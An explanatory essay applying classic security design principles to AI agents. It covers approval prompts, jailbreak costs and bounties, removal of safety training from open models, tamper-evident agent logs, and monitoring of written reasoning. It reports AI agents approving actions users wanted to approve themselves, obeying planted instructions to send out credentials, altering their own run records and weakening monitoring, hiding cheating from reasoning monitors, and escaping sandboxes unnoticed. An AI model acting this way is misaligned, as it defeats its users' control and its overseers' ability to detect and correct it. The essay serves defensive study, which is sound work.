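| "Needs approval" for a tool in the Claude chatbot | Claude always asks first | Claude sometimes approved the action itself, for example to create an email draft |
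| Permission for Claude Cowork to use a folder | The user can withdraw it later | Nothing in the app let the user withdraw it for that session |
| A sandbox for Claude Code's shell commands | The sandbox confines everything the agent does | Built-in file tools and some add-ons run outside it |
| "Do you trust this folder?" | Nothing in the folder runs before the user answers | A settings file in the folder could run code first, until Anthropic fixed this |

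Michael and Roesner object that such designs give users the appearance of control while reducing their actual control. When they asked Claude why it had not requested approval, it claimed to have inferred permission from their prompt. That inference may have been reasonable, but a user who chose "Needs approval" had asked to approve actions explicitly. OpenAI's Codex had a clearer design, in which automatic review was a separate setting that was off by default.

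Software can narrow the gap by showing users what a rule would do instead of repeating their words. After the bookkeeper writes her instruction, the payment service could show her that the rule allows payments to the 212 suppliers on the approved list and would have blocked three of last month's payments. She could then see that one of the three was the rent, without reading a formal policy.

### When to ask and when to decide for the user

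Users pay more attention to some questions than to others. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of requests to run a command, but they reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a programmer may just want a different design. But the rejections show that people read a question when it concerns something they understand and care about.

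The bookkeeper could face a similar choice. If her assistant handles 40 invoices a day and asks permission for each of the five tool calls an invoice requires, she gets 200 prompts a day, most of them about reading messages and looking up suppliers. The company could instead have it ask only when a supplier's bank details have changed or an amount is unusually high. She might then get two prompts a day, each about something she can check by phoning the supplier.

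An approval prompt should not make users responsible for a decision they aren't equipped to make. Anthropic decided that users of Claude Cowork, a version of Claude for office work, should not have to judge shell commands they can't read. Cowork therefore runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains only the folders the user has chosen.

Fixed limits also protect users who have been deceived. In February 2026, during an authorised exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code emailed instructions. Among ordinary setup steps, the instructions told the agent to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes does little to help in such a case, because the user supplied the instructions himself. Keeping the credentials out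 of the agent's reach or blocking the outside address would have prevented this.

Designers who decide for users will sometimes be wrong about what those users need. Michael and Roesner criticise commercial agents for often offering only constant prompts or an automatic reviewer that users can barely control. They recommend that users be able to change their permissions at any time, which only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly allow. If a limit is wrong and nobody can adjust it, people will do the work in another program without that limit.

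The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode is designed never to approve sending private code or secrets to an outside service, but users can still run the command themselves or leave auto mode. Either takes more effort than clicking "approve", so users are less likely to do it by reflex. An organisation may want a stricter rule for its most sensitive data that only an administrator can override. The administrator then has to answer requests quickly, because an employee with a deadline may otherwise send the file from a personal account.

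## Work factor: what it costs to defeat an AI safeguard

The work factor principle compares what it takes to defeat a mechanism with an attacker's resources. It is one of two principles that Saltzer and Schroeder thought applied only imperfectly to computers. A little extra effort may stop an employee in a hurry, but it may not stop an attacker who is willing to spend weeks. Saltzer and Schroeder's example is a four-letter password, which would take weeks to guess by typing but less than half a second with a computer trying a million guesses a second.

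The designer can easily offset the faster computer by requiring longer passwords. There are about 209 billion eight-letter passwords, and the same computer would need 58 hours to try them all. Each added letter requires one more keystroke from the user and multiplies the attacker's work by 26.

Many protection mechanisms don't allow this kind of calculation. If a system checks a list of names correctly, no sequence of guesses will open a file for someone who isn't on the list. An attacker can look for a mistake in the program instead, but nobody can say in advance how long it will take to find one. Karger and Schell knew that breaking into Multics took 257 hours only because they had already done it.

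### The price of an attempt

A trained safeguard is in some ways more like the password. It fails on some fraction of attempts, and testers can measure that fraction. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q and costs c, and the attempts are independent. An attacker then needs 1/q attempts on average, so

expected cost = c/q

If each attempt has a probability q = 0.001 of succeeding and costs $0.05, the expected cost of a success is $50. Half of all attackers would succeed within 693 attempts, or about $35, but one in 20 would spend more than $150. Better training that cut q to 0.0001 would raise the expected cost to $500, and a tenfold fall in the price of an attempt would then bring it back to $50.

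Whether $50 is a lot depends on what the attacker gains. At five cents an attempt, a criminal sending an $88,000 invoice would profit on average if more than about one attempt in 1.8 million succeeded. If the payment service refuses anything over $5,000 and the criminal can collect only once, more than one attempt in 100,000 would have to succeed. A limit outside the model therefore makes the attack less profitable without making the model harder to fool.

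The formula is wrong if the attempts are not independent. Suppose an attacker knows 100 methods, of which 99 never work on a particular model and one works a tenth of the time. The average success rate is still 0.001, but an attacker who only repeats one of the 99 will never succeed, while one who starts with the working method will spend about 50 cents. Attackers also learn from their failures, which is how adaptive attacks defeated many defences that had done well against fixed attacks.

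For this reason, the success rate of single attempts is a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker will succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports some results by number of attempts. In a test of prompt injection, attackers with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 percent against its predecessor. If every scenario were equally hard and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed against Astra about 45 percent of the time. But the rate would hardly rise above 8.5 percent if Astra were immune in most scenarios and weak in a few. The 15-attempt figure alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

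The formula also assumes that every attacker starts from nothing. Stealing one person's password doesn't open anyone else's account, but a jailbreak that works for one user of a chatbot usually works for the others, and sometimes on other models. If a jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and 1,000 people split the cost, each pays $14 plus the cost of running it. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity has separate scores for how easily an attacker can obtain a technique and how much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. A public technique gets the full score for ease of obtaining it, even if it took months to discover.

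### Hours of expert work

The best public measurements of effort come from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known way past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse. The second system took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

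Progress on safeguards was uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that defeating them took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. In data from a public competition, more capable models were not much harder to break, and capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attack. The AI Security Institute attributes most of the variation to how much work developers put into their safeguards.

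In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This is slightly less than the seven hours in the earlier test, but it may still be an improvement, because that test concerned biology, which companies had generally protected better than other subjects.

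Expert hours are an imperfect measure of work factor. A novice would probably take far longer, while software can replace some of the expert's time. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once somebody has built such a tool, the next attack may require mostly computing time.

### Bounties for breaking a classifier

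Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack the classifiers that guard its models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first test, in which 183 people spent over 3,000 hours trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single "universal" jailbreak. Nobody earned the full $15,000 prize. Anthropic tested a later version, which refused fewer harmless questions, in a public demonstration in February 2025. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four entrants then got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

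Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested the original design again along with three successors.

| System | Effort in the test | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Over 3,000 hours | 0 |
| 2025 public demonstration | About 3,700 hours | 1 |
| Original design, tested again | 695,000 attempts | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 attempts | 1, after 100 hours |
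| Two such classifiers, the cheaper one screening first | 569,000 attempts | 0 |
| 2026 production system | 1,736 hours, about 198,000 attempts | 0 |

The 3,700 hours spent in the public demonstration is the total for 339 participants, most of whom failed. The winners spent only a small part of that time, so the total overstates the work their jailbreak took. The 27 hours in the later test understates the work an attacker should expect, because it covers only the people who succeeded. An attacker deciding whether to start would have to allow for the chance of spending 27 hours and finding nothing.

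The counts of zero also need careful interpretation. Experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, using substantial effort and automated tools. For the production system, testers found one serious flaw short of a universal jailbreak, after 30 hours. At the original design's rate, the same number of attempts would be expected to produce between three and four such flaws. If the production system were no better than the original and the discoveries were independent, there would be about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The production system is probably stronger, but this result alone is only modest evidence of that.

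According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new system adds about 1 percent to the defender's computing, compared with 23.7 percent for the 2025 version, and refuses 0.05 percent of harmless requests.

Disguising a request can also leave the attacker with a worse answer. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised difficult science questions in two ways, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one disguise and 32 percent with the other. Because the loss varied so much, they expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

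### The cheapest model that will answer

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures the cost in dollars. The research nonprofit used software to combine known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Finding one that covered every subject tested cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that an attacker using its software would have to spend more than $14,000.

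These figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold, so a skilled attacker with a better method might pay less than $14,000.

Someone who only wants an answer will choose the cheapest model that can give it. Smith mentions a textbook by Charles and Shari Lawrence Pfleeger that treats this idea as a separate principle called "easiest penetration." Making Fable 5 twice as hard to break won't stop someone who can get the same help from Grok for $58, but it matters when Fable 5 can do something the other models can't.

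Anthropic's draft scale compares a jailbreak with the tools attackers already have. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would now score zero because ordinary security scanners detect the flaw.

Safeguards on open-weight models are often the cheapest of all to defeat, because anyone can download the models' parameters and change them. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. Dmitrii Volkov's *Badllama 3* (2024) reported doing the same to the smaller Llama 3 model in one minute and the larger one in 30 minutes, on a single graphics processor. A developer's filters on its own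 hosted service don't make either attack harder, because the person running the downloaded model can leave them out.

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model reveals less if someone removes its refusals. The AI Security Institute found early evidence that this can work but considers its precision and effectiveness in practice unclear.

Open models also limit how long a safeguard on a hosted model remains useful. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

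### When AI searches for the flaw

AI also reduces the work needed to attack ordinary software. Suppose security researchers use an AI model to audit a programming language that most of the world's websites use, and find a critical flaw. The language's developers publish a fix, but every website must still install it.

Publishing the fix can also help attackers. Anthropic notes that they can sometimes work out how to exploit a flaw from a public report or the fix itself. If AI lets them do this in hours instead of weeks, many of the websites will still be vulnerable when the attacks begin.

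Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that anyone could estimate the time needed to find a flaw. A model can now work through a program file by file at a known price, so an auditor can predict what the search will cost. This makes the search a little more like trying passwords, although the auditor still cannot predict whether it will find anything.

The search also no longer needs an expert at every step. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without step-by-step human guidance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several unknown flaws in tests on real systems, although it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved.

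A safeguard on such a model therefore also protects other people's software. Suppose a jailbreak costs $50 and the model then needs $500 of computing to find a flaw in a bank's website. The bank may have assumed that an attack would take a specialist several months, but the website's work factor is now $550.

Defenders can use the same methods. OpenAI trains its models against automated attackers and reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Software developers also benefit when finding flaws takes less work, because fixing a flaw removes it for every attacker. But a fix protects only the computers where someone installs it, and an attacker needs just one remaining flaw.

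### When a higher price is enough

Making a safeguard harder to defeat works well against many casual attackers who each do limited harm. Suppose 10,000 people would use a chatbot for petty fraud if it took no effort, but only 10 would if it took 30 hours. If each causes $1,000 of damage, total damage falls from $10 million to $10,000, and the company can accept that a determined person will still get through.

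The same safeguard may be inadequate if a single success is catastrophic. Suppose the 10 people who remain want to start an epidemic, and each has a 2 percent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. The safeguard deterred 9,990 less committed people, but most of them would probably have given up anyway.

The jailbreak is only part of the work such an attacker has to do. Making a biological weapon also takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and a jailbreak that adds 30 hours to a project of several years changes very little. If the model's advice could replace years of training, however, withholding it might make the project infeasible. The relevant comparison is between the total effort and resources the attack requires with the model's help and without it.

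Making a safeguard harder to defeat can also delay attackers. The AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer" between the time defenders learn of a dangerous capability and the time malicious people can easily use it. How much this delay helps depends on what the defenders have to do. Four months may be enough to find and fix the worst flaws in a web browser, but it is very little time to develop a vaccine and produce it for a whole population.

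Raising the price of each attempt doesn't deter an attacker who doesn't pay it. When OpenAI's agents spent days working their way into Hugging Face, OpenAI supplied the computing, so a higher price would have made no difference to them. The company can instead limit the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success, an agent that must stop after 10 has about a 1 percent chance of getting through, whereas an agent that can make 10,000 is almost certain to succeed. The software has to count attempts across all the agents working on related tasks, because 1,000 agents with 10 attempts each also make 10,000.

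## Compromise recording: logs and detection when prevention fails

A company needs records to count its agents' attempts, and it also needs them after an attempt succeeds. Compromise recording, the last of the ten principles, covers the second case. Saltzer and Schroeder reported a suggestion that designers could reliably record a loss instead of building more elaborate mechanisms to prevent it.

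Their damaged filing cabinet reveals a theft only because the thief can't mend it before the next user opens it. Their commander can replace a compromised plan only if he learns of the loss before the battle and has another plan that will work. Compromise recording therefore has three conditions:

- The record survives the intruder.
- Someone reads it in time to act.
- The owner can repair the loss.

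If the cabinet held medical records, the hospital could still detect the theft from the damage, but it could not undo the patients' loss of privacy.

Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that computers could meet the first condition, because an intruder can erase his traces, as Karger and Schell had done on Multics.

### Records an intruder can't quietly change

The simplest remedy is to send each log entry to another computer immediately, so that an intruder who takes over the first machine can't reach the entries already sent. Cryptographers later made it possible to detect changes made by the log's own keeper. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta published a way to time-stamp digital documents in 1991, and Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a design for secure audit logs in 1999.

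*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, uses a common method called a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. Entry n has content cₙ and the fingerprint

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, cₙ)

Altering entry 40 changes its fingerprint and every later one, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find a mismatch. An intruder with full control of the log could hide the mismatch by replacing all of those fingerprints, so the operator regularly copies the latest fingerprint to a place the intruder can't change. If an auditor already holds h₁₀₀, the fingerprint of entry 100, rewriting entry 40 will produce a different h₁₀₀ and expose the change.

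Logs may also contain personal data that the operator has to delete. The chain in *aiAuthZ* covers a fingerprint of this data instead of the data, so the operator can erase the data and still verify the chain.

Operators have reason to protect logs and monitoring from their own agents. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter their own run records and weaken the monitoring of internal work.

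### An unaltered log can still be false

A hash chain shows that log entries haven't changed since they were written, but not that they were true or that none are missing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident design, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

In most agents, the harness (the software that carries out the model's tool calls) also writes the record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They then made one harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others, and its hash chain verified all 28 false records.

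Records can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, omitted tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs. For example, when the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

Careful readers miss many such faults. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records. One model detected 49 percent of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the untouched records, while panels of three people detected 37 percent and wrongly flagged 10 percent. Another model detected 85 percent but wrongly flagged 42 percent of the untouched records.

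Their remedy is a second record, or ledger, that the harness doesn't write:

1. The harness runs in an environment whose only network exit is a logging proxy. The proxy records everything the harness sends to the model and everything the model returns.
2. A separate logger records every program that starts and every file that changes.
3. The ledger's entries form a hash chain, and a public service time-stamps the latest one.
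4. After the run, software splits the harness's record into pieces, such as one tool call or one tool's output, and looks for each piece in the ledger. A piece that is missing from the ledger is an invention or an alteration.
5. The software then searches in the other direction. Anything in the ledger that is missing from the harness's record is an omission.

In a test with the rules fixed beforehand, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for inventions raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, and the check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them because SWE-agent had dropped calls. On an earlier set, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. The researchers then revised the rules to exempt more of the text that harnesses legitimately write themselves, which reduced the number flagged.

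The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to invent entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence passed. The researchers closed this gap by changing one line.

The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the method may be harder to use on agents that run for days. An operator could also falsify the ledger, but the company that hosts the model may keep its own copy of every call. Dai and colleagues retrieved 708 of these copies, and all matched the ledger.

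Accountants have long done something similar when they compare a company's books with its bank statements. The invoice assistant can't alter the bank's record of its payments. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes extending this to other services. Each service would sign a receipt for every request from an agent, encrypt the receipt so only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log.

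Comparing a log with a second record may reveal a gap without explaining it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log shows three emails with attachments sent to outsiders, while the mail gateway delivered four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route the log doesn't cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

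*HANSARD* (2026) proposes numbering the log entries for each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents, so that a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence. However, this method covers only recorded channels.

### Compromises that leave no trace

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals intact. A log might show who read the file, but the servers that run the model read it routinely. Unusual network traffic may be a better sign. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up a terabyte, which a thief could send out in under three hours at 100 megabytes per second. If the company limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the same theft takes more than 11 days, which gives the company much longer to notice.

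Poisoned training data is harder to detect. The model may behave normally until it receives a particular input, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can hide some backdoors from any feasible inspection. The model can also acquire unwanted traits from data that looks harmless, as in the experiments with number sequences.

A developer can record the source of each batch of training data and which models were trained on it. These records won't reveal poisoned data, but if someone later finds that a source was bad, the developer will know which models to withdraw. Repairing a model may require retraining it, because deleting the bad data doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

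### Written reasoning as a record

If the invoice assistant pays a fraudster, the log will record the payment but not the reason for it. Hidden text may have deceived the model, it may have misread an honest invoice, or its training may have given it bad aims. Each cause needs a different repair. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can help identify the cause. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, one agent had written that running code on the company's systems would be unauthorized.

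Experiments in 2025 gave reasons both to use a model's written reasoning as evidence and to distrust it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to detect cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, but only 60 percent when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers trained too hard against reasoning that revealed cheating, the monitored model learned to cheat without mentioning it.

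In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) followed this problem through 2026. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts and concluded that the foundations of current oversight would probably erode unless developers acted to preserve them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

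According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could, without writing any steps, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though this was difficult to sustain over very long texts.

AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed at least three times as often as earlier models. The model tested was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the figure excludes the many runs in which it refused to try. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

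Models may also write differently when they know they are monitored. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after it told them about a monitor. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it saw no sign that the trend would reverse on its own.

Investigators should give more weight to reasoning that reveals a bad plan than to reasoning that looks innocent. Finding a plan to deceive a user is a good reason to stop an agent, but finding no such plan is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

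### Alerts and the people who read them

Suppose hidden text makes the assistant send a fraudster $5,000 every hour. The company loses $5,000 if someone stops it within ten minutes of the first payment, but about $300,000 if nobody looks for 60 hours over a weekend.

Large companies can't have people read everything their agents do. If a company's agents make a million tool calls a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff will receive 1,000 false alerts a day. Checking each for five minutes would take about ten people working full time. They would probably learn to dismiss the alerts, as people do with browser warnings.

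Decoys produce far fewer false alerts. Saltzer and Schroeder mention Hollingsworth's suggestion that designers secretly build in apparent flaws and monitor attempts to exploit them, though they considered this counterintelligence and outside their paper's scope. A company could leave a fake password where no agent has any reason to look and treat any use of it as serious.

Detection also makes repeated attempts riskier for the attacker. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q, and each failed attempt has a probability d of prompting a response that stops the attacker for good. The chance that the attacker succeeds first is

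q / (q + (1 − q)d)

With q = 0.001 and d = 0.05, this is about 2 percent, whereas an attacker who can keep trying indefinitely will almost certainly succeed eventually.

But someone has to respond to what the logs and alerts show. OpenAI's staff correctly diagnosed the alert of June 27 and let the test continue. In a separate incident at AISI, agents in a cybersecurity test took sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had added real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access.

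### Legal duties to log and report

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed this duty from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. Zhao gives August 2, 2028 as the date for AI built into certain regulated products.

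Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't say which records would settle a claim or who should write them. A company could perhaps comply with a log written entirely by its agent's harness, the kind that Dai and colleagues found outsiders can't check. The Act will generally require companies to keep these logs for at least six months. Six months would have been too short for the Multics trap door, which an audit found about a year after Karger and Schell published their report.

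The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amendment did not postpone existing duties on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones already have to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and was scheduled to take effect in January 2027.

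Under these laws, developers can report only the incidents they notice. California's definition covers stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so a developer that discovers a theft that has caused neither may have no duty under this law to report it.

### Losses that can't be repaired

A company can replace a stolen password in minutes and restore a deleted file from a backup, so a good record may be enough protection for either. A record offers less protection for model weights. If they were stolen, the developer could train a better model and regain its commercial lead, much as a commander can replace a compromised plan, but the stolen copy would remain just as useful for cyberattacks.

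Designers can sometimes add a delay to make an action reversible. If the payment service holds every first payment to a new account for 24 hours, the bookkeeper has a day to read the record and cancel a fraudulent one. A delay doesn't help if the action is urgent or if nobody checks the record in time. If an agent gives a patient a fatal dose, a perfect log may help the hospital protect later patients, but preventing that death would have required a limit on the dose.
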